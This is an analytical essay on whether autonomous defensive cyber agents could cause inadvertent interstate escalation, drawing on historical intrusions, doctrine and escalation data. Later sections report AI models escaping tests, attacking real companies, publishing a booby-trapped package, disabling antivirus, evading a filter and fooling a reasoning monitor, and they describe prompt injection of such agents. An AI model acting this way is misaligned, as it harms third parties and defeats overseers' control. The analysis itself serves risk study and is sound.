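The second premise is therefore more defensible if it means that a target often cannot tell defensive spying from preparation for attack quickly, or from a single machine. Given weeks and a clear pattern of victims, investigators can reach a confident view, as they did with Volt Typhoon. A defensive agent would also have little control over the location clue. If a hacking group relayed its traffic through a hijacked computer at a foreign water company, an agent that followed the group would leave traces there, where they would look most like preparation for sabotage.

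### An example with numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how the same traces can lead to different decisions. The numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a government finds an intruder who has copied passwords, mapped the network and installed an implant. Call this the footprint. An intruder preparing an attack would leave it with probability 0.9, and one carrying out defensive reconnaissance with probability 0.6. In peacetime the government thinks 5% of such intruders are preparing an attack. After finding the footprint, it should revise the probability to

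0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.615, or about 7%.

In a crisis, the same government might start from 40%. The footprint then gives

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 50%.

Suppose that ignoring a real attack does ten times as much harm as responding, that a response does the same harm whether or not the threat is real, and that it always stops the attack. Responding then does less expected harm than ignoring the threat when the probability of an attack is above 10%.

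| | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of attack preparation before examining the footprint | 5% | 40% |
| Probability afterwards | 7% | 50% |
| Threshold for responding | 10% | 10% |
| Decision | Tolerate | Respond |

The footprint adds little to the government's suspicion in either case. It multiplies the odds of attack preparation by 1.5, while the change from peace to crisis multiplies them by almost 13. In the crisis, the government's suspicion is already above its threshold before its engineers examine anything. Lowering a 40% suspicion to 10% would require a footprint six times as likely to come from a defender as from an attacker, so a defensive agent would need to behave very differently from a spy or saboteur.

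The threshold depends heavily on the response. Removing the intruder does the government little harm, so it makes sense even when the probability of an attack is low. A military strike might harm the government nearly as much as the attack it is supposed to prevent. If it did 80% as much harm, the government would need to be more than 80% sure an attack was coming, and the crisis figure of 50% would not justify the strike. The example therefore supports the claim that a crisis makes some response more likely, but gives much less support to the claim that the response will be violent.

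### How a government might react

A crisis also makes discovery more likely. Buchanan and Cunningham expect states to search their networks harder when they fear an attack, so an implant that has been in place for years could be found when tensions are high. Leaders may not have time to investigate and clean the network, and may decide to use a military system before the intruder can disable it.

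Leaders who already distrust the other state will probably see the intrusion as further evidence of hostility. Anger may make them more willing to retaliate, while fear may make them more cautious. The specialists who would recognise a routine intrusion may not be present, and senior officials may rely on misleading analogies. For example, as US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work described fairly minor operations against Islamic State as dropping "cyberbombs".

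In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, its military found intruders in its logistics and communications networks, an episode known as Solar Sunrise. John Campbell, the general in charge of information operations on the Joint Staff, feared that disabling one part of the system could delay a deployment. The White House official Richard Clarke later recalled that officials had "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

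In Moonlight Maze, which ran from 1998 into 1999, Russian hackers broke into unclassified American networks. John Hamre, then deputy defence secretary, told congressional committees that the country was in the middle of a "cyber war". The US government entered Russian computers to learn more, which was itself a defensive intrusion. Neither Moonlight Maze nor Solar Sunrise led to the use of force. In Solar Sunrise, investigators identified the culprits before the government had acted on its mistaken attribution. An agent programmed to respond within seconds would not have waited for the investigators.

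Governments also tolerate a great deal of spying. In *China's Cyber Crisis Management*, Segal expects the United States and China to accept cyber espionage as a constant in their relationship, though he warns that cyber operations during a crisis could provoke a military response. Even then, according to Buchanan and Cunningham, a government might hold back because it doubts that the intruder could do much damage, or because it takes the threat seriously but decides that the dispute is not worth a war.

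They conclude that inadvertent escalation between the United States and China "cannot be dismissed", but accept that their evidence could also support the view that cyber operations pose no such danger. The two countries had not had a military crisis since both acquired these capabilities in the mid-2000s. China's weaker conventional forces would also have discouraged it from striking during those years, and that restraint may fade as the military balance evens out.

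### Intrusions that came before force

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the best-documented case in which intrusions preceded a war. Microsoft's *An overview of Russia’s cyberattack activity in Ukraine* (2022) dates the preparations to as early as March 2021, when hacking groups linked to Russia stepped up their operations against organisations in Ukraine or allied with it. One group broke into Kitsoft, a company that provided IT services to the government, and used that access in January 2022 to destroy data at several of Kitsoft's clients. On 23 February, the day before the invasion, another group wiped about 300 systems at more than a dozen organisations. An attack on the satellite company Viasat came an hour before the invasion, according to the EU declaration reproduced in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022).

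Microsoft found it hard to tell when long-term espionage had become preparation for the invasion, even though it had unusually good access to victims' systems and was writing after the war had begun. A Ukrainian official looking at one compromised mail server in the summer of 2021 would have found it much harder.

It is less clear whether the United States used a cyber attack to cut power in Caracas during its operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. President Trump said that "a certain expertise" had turned off the city's lights, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited Cyber Command among others with "layering different effects". Cyber Command told Axios that it was proud to support the operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). But CyberScoop reported that neither the command nor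 the Pentagon had confirmed a cyber attack on the grid.

*Layered Ambiguity*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, attributes the blackout in Venezuela to jamming and graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment, and possibly also to cyber effects. The Venezuelan grid had already been failing for years. RUSI thinks the United States "almost certainly" had access to Venezuelan networks beforehand, but does not know whether it used that access to cause damage or only to collect intelligence.

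*Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Cyber Command and Space Command acted to disable Iranian communications before the bombing began on 28 February 2026. The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* quotes Caine calling the two commands "first movers".

Israel's part in the same campaign shows how spying alone can help an attack. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and used them to track the bodyguards of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whom an Israeli air strike killed on the first day. The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026) relays that nearly all the city's cameras had sent encrypted images to servers in Israel. The Dutch had also watched people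 through a hacked camera, but to find out who was attacking their allies, and an engineer who found either intrusion would have seen somebody copying video.

These cases make suspicion more reasonable, particularly of American intrusions. In the illustrative example, a government that started from 7% instead of 5% would reach the response threshold in peacetime. However, intrusions linked to wars are not representative of intrusions in general. Microsoft reports that about 93% of the Russian state-backed activity on its online services through 2021 was aimed at NATO members, which Russia did not invade. In all three cases it was the intruder that used force, and no government struck first because it had found an intruder. The cases therefore support the claim that defensive entry resembles attack preparation, but they do not show that the victim will respond as if to an attack.

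### Chinese and Russian concepts

How a government interprets an intrusion also depends on how its officers have learned to classify cyber operations. Buchanan and Cunningham studied texts from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, treats cyber surveillance and cyber attack as essentially the same in technical principle. An operator may need to "just press a key" to turn one into the other. The book concludes that the two cannot be separated. A 2017 book from China's National Defence University describes cyber conflict as already existing in peacetime and merging directly into war.

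Reforms in 2015 and 2016 also brought the PLA's units for cyber attack, defence and espionage together in a new Strategic Support Force. China dissolved that force in 2024 and gave its cyber units a separate command. In a 2016 speech, Xi Jinping said that intruders could stay hidden in a network for years and that China did not know whether those who had entered were friends or enemies.

Chinese strategists show little concern in these texts about misreading an intrusion. According to the 2013 book, reconnaissance is unlikely to set off a crisis or a war because every country does it. Some Chinese scholars point out that states seldom retaliate militarily even for cyber attacks. Buchanan and Cunningham suspect that the PLA had not yet thought the problem through, though they allow that it may have judged the risk manageable. Their sources are unofficial or old, and practice may have changed.

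A 2011 Russian defence ministry document, which Microsoft quotes, defines information warfare as a confrontation that includes damaging critical information systems, undermining political, economic and social systems, and psychologically manipulating the public. Under this definition, breaking into a broadcaster's computers and spreading rumours about a government belong to the same kind of conflict. An officer trained to think this way might see a foreign software agent on a Russian media company's server as part of a political campaign, even if the agent was only following a hacker.

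American officials have been more explicit about the danger but more confident that they can control it. President Obama's 2012 directive on cyber operations required presidential approval for any operation likely to have serious consequences, even if it only collected intelligence. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, said of a Russian intrusion in 2015 that it "can't be good for anybody to be inside of our networks", whatever the motive. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed very worried that the other would misread its spying. In 2020 they had no crisis hotline dedicated to cyber incidents.

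### Intrusions near nuclear command systems

Misreading defensive spying as preparation for attack would matter most when the spying targets systems that detect a nuclear attack or carry orders to nuclear forces. Acton (2020) argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that even purely defensive spying on these systems is dangerous. Nuclear-armed states have a strong defensive reason to watch each other's forces, especially in a crisis, to see any preparations for a launch. Hacking could let them watch continuously, which satellites cannot do.

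Acton expects a target that discovers the spying to have two fears. The first is that the stolen data will help the spying state destroy the target's weapons. For example, a state planning to strike mobile missiles before launch would want to know their locations. A country hiding missiles from satellites rarely learns whether its camouflage has worked, but one that finds an intruder knows that some of its defences have failed.

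The second fear is that the espionage is really an attack. Analysts may need longer to understand a piece of malware than leaders have to decide how to respond. Even if analysts establish that the malware can only copy data, someone could use the same security hole to bring in something destructive until the hole is found and closed.

China or Russia might then worry about losing the ability to retaliate. At the extreme, a state might use its nuclear weapons before it lost them, but Acton thinks it could also issue threats or disperse its mobile missiles. The United States is more confident that its arsenal would survive, but its leaders might take interference with early-warning systems as a sign that Russia was about to launch a limited nuclear strike and wanted to weaken American missile defences first. American policy in 2018 explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks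 on such systems.

Nuclear command systems are among the best-protected networks anywhere, and Acton accepts that a cyber attack could probably delay a launch at most, and would affect some systems more than others. But the target's beliefs drive escalation, and Russian experts disagree about the danger. Three of them, including a former general in the missile forces, judged the command systems isolated and probably not vulnerable. Another, Sergey Rogov, called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces. Chinese analysts have shown acute concern about their own country's systems. A government that believes it might not notice a cyber attack could even mistake an ordinary equipment failure for one.

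A defensive agent could cause this problem without being ordered to go near nuclear forces. The United States uses some communications and early-warning systems for both nuclear and conventional operations, and other countries may do the same. An agent following a hacker through a conventional military network could therefore reach a nuclear one without recognising it, and its operators might have no map that distinguished the two. Acton gives the related example of malware spreading accidentally from conventional systems into nuclear ones.

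No publicly known intrusion has set off a nuclear alert, so Acton's case rests mainly on incentives. The earlier example suggests that a government would first respond by dispersing its missiles. If dispersal would be a hundredth as bad for it as losing them, the threshold for dispersing falls to 1%, and the peacetime suspicion of 7% is enough. The government would be acting out of caution, but its rival would see by satellite that nuclear missiles were leaving their bases.

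## What autonomy adds: speed, scale, error and manipulation

Human operators could cause any of the misunderstandings described so far. The fourth premise is that software acting alone would cause more of them, because it would enter foreign systems more often, work faster, make more mistakes and leave people fewer chances to step in. Each claim needs its own evidence. There is now fairly good evidence that agents misjudge the limits of their authority, because several AI companies caught their own models doing so in 2026. The evidence on speed is weaker, although speed attracts a lot of attention.

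### Speed

Human teams pause between the steps of an operation while someone drafts a plan, a commander approves it, and a lawyer checks which country the target server is in. In Solar Sunrise, the 1998 intrusions that American officials blamed on Iraq, such a pause gave investigators time to find the real culprits. An agent that completed every step within a minute would leave no time for such an investigation or for contacting the other government.

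Two automated defenders could increase the risk of escalation, because each might treat the other's response as a new attack. Something similar happened in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each rule was sensible by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round, and it reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in.

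The same arithmetic applies to retaliation. Suppose one agent responds to an intrusion with 0.8 times the force it suffered, and the other with 1.2 times. A full round multiplies the force by 0.96, so the exchange slowly dies out even though one side overreacts. But if each side overestimates the force of the other's attacks by 30%, the multiplier becomes 0.96 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 1.6, and the exchange grows. People make the same misjudgements, but they may take days over each round and notice the pattern. Programs could finish ten rounds before an operator read the first alert, and by then the force would have grown more than a hundredfold. There is no public record of two states' defensive agents doing this.

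*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes an extreme version, a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate by itself if its government had been destroyed or cut off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar think it would appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons, and that competition will push governments to field such systems before testing them fully. The paper is about offensive weapons, and they found no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. A defensive agent with authority to disable foreign servers would pose a milder form of the same danger.

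It is unclear how much AI will speed up operations. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that copying files and scanning directories already happen at machine speed, and that AI models are slow by comparison. The gains are in tasks that used to need human thought, such as finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Lohn also expects people to keep making strategic decisions themselves, so a government might take as long as ever to decide whether to retaliate.

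Victims can be slower still. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It was able to contact two of them, and neither had noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its longer review in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, found that each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so somebody watching could have stopped it. Slower software would not have helped in these cases, because the problem was a lack of attention. Speed matters more when an agent disables something at once, or when the other side has also automated its response.

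Faster access might even make crises safer. States place implants in rivals' networks early because they cannot count on getting in later. Lohn argues that if agents could get in on demand, attackers would feel less pressure to place implants during a crisis, or to use their access before losing it. Governments would then find fewer suspicious implants during a crisis, but only if their rivals trusted the agents to work when needed.

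### Scale

Suppose that a state's operators enter foreign systems 20 times a year for defensive reasons, and that each entry has a 0.1% chance of looking like an attack to the government concerned. The expected number of false alarms is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. If autonomous agents make 2,000 entries a year and are exactly as careful as the people were, the expected number rises to 2 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that scale alone could multiply a state's expected number of false alarms a hundredfold.

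The calculation assumes that the entries are independent, meaning that one alarm does not change the chance of another. That is unlikely to hold for copies of the same program. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers because they all ran the same code. Suppose the 2,000 entries came in 100 batches of 20, and each batch either passed unnoticed or raised 20 alarms together. The expected number of alarms would still be 2, but the chance of any alarm in a given year would fall to about 10%. If alarms did come, somebody would find 20 intrusions at once, which would look much more like the start of a campaign.

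Familiarity could also reduce the risk. A government that finds harmless intrusions every week may learn to clean them up without alerting ministers, much as network administrators ignore routine scans. The table includes a case in which familiarity makes each entry ten times less likely to cause alarm.

| Case | Chance of alarm per entry | Expected alarms a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
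| 20 entries by people | 0.1% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 2,000 independent entries by agents | 0.1% | 2 | 86% |
| 2,000 entries in 100 all-or-nothing batches | 0.1% | 2 | 10% |
| 2,000 independent entries, discounted by the target | 0.01% | 0.2 | 18% |

The chance per entry would have to fall a hundredfold to bring the risk back to 2%. A target that had learned to discount intrusions so heavily might also miss a real attack. It would probably discount them less in a crisis, when governments are already much more suspicious.

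Numbers like 2,000 are plausible for software. In a single run of the Anthropic tests, a Claude model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others. Lohn also expects more operations to raise the odds that at least one crosses a threshold, and thinks victims may start to respond to the total. But Lohn notes that if cyber attacks become easier, they also become a more attractive way to retaliate, which may keep a dispute inside cyberspace.

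Cheaper operations would change which systems states enter, as well as how often. Entering a military network usually takes long preparation, which discourages casual intrusions. If an agent could do the work for a small sum, more states would try, including some that know little about how a rival's networks are connected. Most mistakes would leave time for diplomacy. The dangerous exception is mistakenly entering a conventional military network that shares equipment with nuclear forces, because the government that owns it might believe it had only minutes to decide how to respond.

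### Blaming the wrong state

In October 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the NSA disclosed that Turla, a Russian hacking group, had hijacked an Iranian one. Turla had obtained the Iranian group's tools and searched the internet for machines the group had infected. It had also broken into the group's control servers and used them to send its own software to the group's victims. The Iranian group almost certainly did not know Turla was doing this.

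If an agent defending one of those victims had traced the intruder's traffic back to the control server, it would have reached an Iranian operation. The trace would have been technically correct, because the commands did come from there. If the agent had then wiped the server, Iran would have suffered an attack in response to a Russian intrusion.

In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, where athletes from North and South Korea marched under one flag. It knocked out the Wi-Fi and the ticketing website. Its makers had forged part of the program's header, which records the tools used to build a file, to match malware from the North Korean group Lazarus. Other fragments resembled the work of Chinese groups. An autonomous agent comparing the program with known samples that night would have found a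 strong match with North Korea. About a month later, researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky showed that the header did not fit the rest of the code. In 2020 American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack.

People make these mistakes as well. In Solar Sunrise, part of the trail ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials who were expecting trouble from Iraq suspected it was responsible. Software with no political information would not have suspected Iraq, but it might well have followed the trail into an Emirati company's network.

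AI may make attribution better or worse. Lohn expects it to connect scattered clues that people would miss, possibly while an incident is still under way. But attackers can tell an AI system to write in the style of a known group, and if many attackers use the same AI tools, their work will look alike. Clues such as motive and the movement of money will remain, but an agent inside a network is less likely to have access to them than any human investigator.

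Some defensive actions do not depend on attribution. An agent can delete malware from a hijacked router without knowing which government controlled the malware, and a mistake about that changes little. Misattribution matters much more when the agent enters the suspected controller's own systems or disables something there.

### Provoking an agent

Lin's catalytic escalation, in which one party sets two others against each other, normally requires deceiving a government. If the government uses an autonomous agent, deceiving the agent could be enough. Lohn observes that defensive agents may be able to stop programs, disconnect systems and wipe machines, and that attackers who can manipulate them may not need to do any damage themselves. Lohn is discussing agents inside the defender's own network, but an agent with authority outside it could do the same damage to someone else's systems.

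The simplest way to manipulate the agent is to feed it false evidence, for example by routing an attack through a third country's servers. Snowden objected to the alleged MonsterMind programme on these grounds.

A newer method, prompt injection, works on agents built on language models. A conventional computer can keep the instructions it runs separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives everything as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably distinguish its operator's orders from text in a file it is reading. An intruder could leave a note in a log claiming that a certain network's owner has approved a clean-up, and the agent might act on it. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who attacked 12 published defences against such methods and got past them, with success rates above 90% for most.

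This weakness matters more outside the defender's own network. Inside it, most of the files an agent reads come from colleagues and ordinary software, but on a hacker's server, the hacker may have written all of them.

A state that wants to damage a third country can usually do so itself, and exposure of the provocation would embarrass it, so the tactic is probably rare. But provocation is easier to rehearse against software than against people. Lohn suggests that a government might acquire a system similar to the one advising its rival and test how it responds. An attacker could also practise on a copy of a commercial model until the trick worked reliably.

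### Agents that left their tests

An agent can also exceed its authority without an adversary deceiving it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six that had reached real organisations. In each, a Claude model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which a player breaks into a practice machine to find hidden data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that had built the environment, had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic found another incident in August.

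The models went wrong in different ways:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four separate runs it found the real company, recognised that it was real, and attacked it anyway, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It took the shared name, and the fact that it could reach the company at all, as permission. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
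- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Early on, its written reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One was a security company's automatic malware scanner, and the model used the credentials it leaked to get into the company's database.
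- **An unreleased research model** spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. After breaking into one company, it realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same exercise, it usually carried on attacking.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into third parties' systems after it had tried to abandon the task and found no way to do so.

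These cases suggest that a model tends to infer its authority from what it can reach and what its task seems to need. A defensive agent told to "stop this intrusion" could likewise infer that it may act on the attacker's server, because the server is reachable and plainly related to the task. The Opus 4.7 result is more encouraging because it suggests that clear statements of authority make a difference. By contrast, making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real barely changed its behaviour until the evidence became unmistakable.

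In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September and now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign of concealment or of goals beyond the exercise. This is somewhat reassuring to people worried about AI systems rebelling, but it would be less reassuring to a foreign government whose network an agent had broken into while carrying out its assigned task.

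A misconfigured connection does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also had agents escape containment, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered real companies' systems, three of them according to The Indian Express.

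The problem is also older than the current models. The founders of Horizon3.ai, which builds autonomous security-testing software, told Axios about a prototype that one of them ran on his home network in 2019. It found the control page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A badly configured firewall then let it out of the home network, and it began scanning other people's systems. Its makers regard such escapes as a familiar engineering problem, and the chief executive accused the AI laboratories of fear-mongering. Security companies with years of experience may well know how to contain their agents, but that experience also shows that agents persistently tend to stray beyond their intended targets.

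### Smaller trespasses

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a second set of cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Most of the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the main pattern as persistence, in which a model worked around a restriction when it could not finish the task as given.

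When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used the flaw to run its calculations there. Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to query data that the public normally pays for. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of an online form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

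Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The case shows how hard it is to define an agent's authority by listing what it may not do, because whoever writes the list must foresee every harmful action. A defender who barred an agent from deleting foreign files might forget to bar it from changing a password.

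Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the police had marked the tip as spam, but the White House reacted more strongly. Its statement, quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, refers to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", and officials began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. The government was responding to a domestic company that had admitted what had happened. A government that discovered the same activity itself and traced it to a rival state's military would have less reason to accept that it was an accident.

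### From test models to defensive agents

The models in the capture-the-flag exercises had instructions to attack something. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally accompany its released models, so that it could measure what the models could do. A defensive agent in ordinary use would have a different task, a stated scope and several layers of monitoring. When Anthropic tested its current safeguards on the three main incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters that ship with one of its coding products would have blocked two of the three. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company's blocking tools also stopped all of the October cases in its tests.

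Six runs out of 141,006 can't be treated as an error rate, because most of the runs may never have had a route to the internet. In a simulated copy of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The scenario was built to provoke this behaviour, and the models wrote each time that they thought the situation was simulated.

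Other differences make the tests look too reassuring. An agent built to pursue intruders abroad would need the hacking skills that normal safeguards suppress, so its operators would probably disable some of those safeguards, as the testers did. It would also face people trying to mislead it, which Claude did not. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that the internet was simulated. A supervisor who relied on an agent's explanations could be misled in the same way.

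Irregular's own experiments, described in *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, come closer to ordinary defensive work. They simulated a company in which agents built on standard language models did three office jobs. In the first test, a group of agents had to fetch a document from an internal website that denied them access. The lead agent did not accept the refusal, so its assistant read the site's source code, found a secret key and forged an administrator's login. In the second, an agent had to download a file that turned out to be malware. When Windows Defender blocked the download, the agent found an administrator's password in a script, switched Defender off and completed the download.

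In the third test, two agents drafted social media posts from technical documents. A security filter blocked a post containing a password. The reviewing agent also objected, but the writing agent persuaded it that management had approved the post. The two agents then hid the password in the text so that the filter did not recognise it.

Irregular reports this behaviour in a "meaningful fraction" of runs and attributes it to four conditions: unrestricted tools such as a command line, prompts that urge the agent to find a way forward, obstacles that an expert hacker would know how to get round, and agents that push each other. Most of these conditions would apply to a defensive agent. Its operators would want it to have broad tools and to keep working after an error, and it would routinely encounter access controls.

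The experiments have limits. Irregular sells security for AI systems, and it had left keys and passwords where an agent could find them, though real companies do that too. Irregular says the tests involved no adversarial prompting, but in the third test a malicious user had asked for the password. All the trespasses also took place inside one fictional company, so they are evidence about agents exceeding their permissions rather than crossing into another network. In the second test, the agent disabled the software protecting the server.

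### Why people may hand over control too early

Waiting until agents are reliable would avoid many of these errors, but Dotterrer and colleagues argue that several problems make waiting difficult and reinforce one another. They call the result a "control deficit". Agents are still brittle and easy to manipulate, so operators do not trust them. Organisations therefore delay using them and do not gain the experience needed to write good rules. Meanwhile, the same technology reaches adversaries, who may adopt it with fewer scruples, leaving less time to fix the technical faults.

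Defensive agents trained by reinforcement learning usually have fixed sets of inputs and actions, so they may need retraining when the size or layout of a network changes or a new defensive measure is added. They also learn from simulations that give them complete information, which no real defender has. Their decisions are hard to explain because what they have learned is stored as numbers in a neural network.

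The argument is the expert judgement of four researchers at one American military institute, and they do not measure how strongly one gap affects another. Organisations can also break the cycle by using agents first where mistakes do little harm, as companies already do when they let software isolate their own laptops. Still, the argument identifies a real danger for external defence. Lohn makes a similar point about the reasons for delegating. Errors may fall if commanders delegate because an agent has proved reliable, but they should expect more mistakes if they delegate because the agent is fast or because there are too many agents to supervise.

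### Where software might do better

Software may also be more careful than human operators, who get tired and angry, mistype addresses, and may be reluctant to stop for fear of losing face. In a crisis they may also suspect the enemy they expect, as American officials did in Solar Sunrise. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents could reduce the errors people make under stress, and that respecting the laws of war does not always require a person in every decision.

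The clearest advantage of software is that its actions can be logged. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, reread what each model had done, and restart a run from any point with different evidence to see whether the outcome changed. Nobody can do that with a human hacker. A government could use such logs to explain an accidental intrusion minute by minute, but the explanation would persuade a rival only if the rival believed the record was complete and genuine. The record of a model's reasoning may also be inaccurate. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

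The case for consistency is weaker. The research model that stopped its attack would usually have continued, so the same software behaved differently across runs in the same situation. In Irregular's experiments, motivational language in the prompts and repeated demands from another agent also helped push agents into breaking rules. Agents may be calmer than a frightened official, but urgent wording in a prompt could have some of the same effects as fear.

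Examining a captured AI agent might also help a foreign government understand why it was placed in its network. Technicians can learn what today's implants are able to do, but seldom what their owners want. Lohn suggests that technicians could test a captured agent to learn under what conditions it would cause damage. An agent that always refused to do harm would be better evidence of defensive intent than any diplomatic assurance. However, its owners could change its instructions remotely at any time, so Lohn expects such tests to be more useful to investigators after an attack than to a government judging an implant it has just found.

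## Do cyber operations escalate? The evidence and its limits

A misread intrusion leads to war only if the victim's response provokes a stronger one and the exchange keeps growing. Researchers have looked for such escalation in records of past incidents, surveys and wargames, and have mostly not found it. Even Buchanan and Cunningham, who worry about misread intrusions, accept in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that these studies show little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation, in peacetime or during conflicts. But people planned and ran the operations in this evidence, usually slowly and after some review. Whether escalation would stay rare if software ran them depends on why it has been rare so far.

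### What rival states have done to each other

Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, tried to replace speculation about cyberwar with a full list of cyber operations between rival states. They and several colleagues later announced an extended second version in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. This version covers 2000 to 2020 and has 433 incidents, or 429 according to Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)*. Each incident is a whole operation, which may include thousands of separate intrusions. About 61% were espionage, 28% were disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic, and 11% were "degradation", which damages or destroys part of a network.

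The compilers score severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for an operation that directly causes mass deaths. A few incidents reach 5 or 6, and none goes higher. Between the last two versions, the number of incidents at level 4 rose by 117%, to 115, while the total rose by 63%. That could mean operations are becoming more serious, or that the compilers have become better at finding serious ones.

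In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), a Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used an earlier version of the dataset to examine retaliation. They counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, of which only 89, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and responses were seldom more severe than the original attack.

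The other 35 cases are directly relevant to defensive agents because 25 of them involved American "active defence" against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. US operators waited inside the adversary's networks, collected intelligence and then struck at particular threats. Most of the stronger retaliation in the data therefore came from defenders working outside their own networks, and it does not seem to have led to a spiral of escalation. Valeriano and Jensen still opposed the more active American policy of 2018 because they thought pre-emptive operations could frighten rivals into overreacting, which the earlier practice of waiting and then responding had avoided.

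Armed responses are much rarer. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites two examples, American drone strikes on Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither widened the conflict, but both hit armed groups with little means of escalating. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) reports that no state had yet answered another state's cyber attack with armed force. After Iran's destructive cyber operations against Albania in 2022, the Albanian government considered invoking NATO's mutual-defence clause but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

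The lack of an armed response in 433 incidents does not rule out a small risk per incident. If every incident has the same chance, p, of provoking an armed response, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)⁴³³, which falls below 5% only if p is more than about 0.7%. The record is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about one in 145. If the 2,000 agent entries a year imagined earlier each carried a 0.7% risk, they would provoke about 14 armed responses a year.

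That upper limit is far too high, because each incident in the dataset covers many intrusions. If an incident represents a hundred intrusions, the limit falls to one armed response in about seven years, and if it represents a thousand, to one in about seventy. The historical count can rule out the most alarming forecasts but cannot show that thousands of extra intrusions would be safe.

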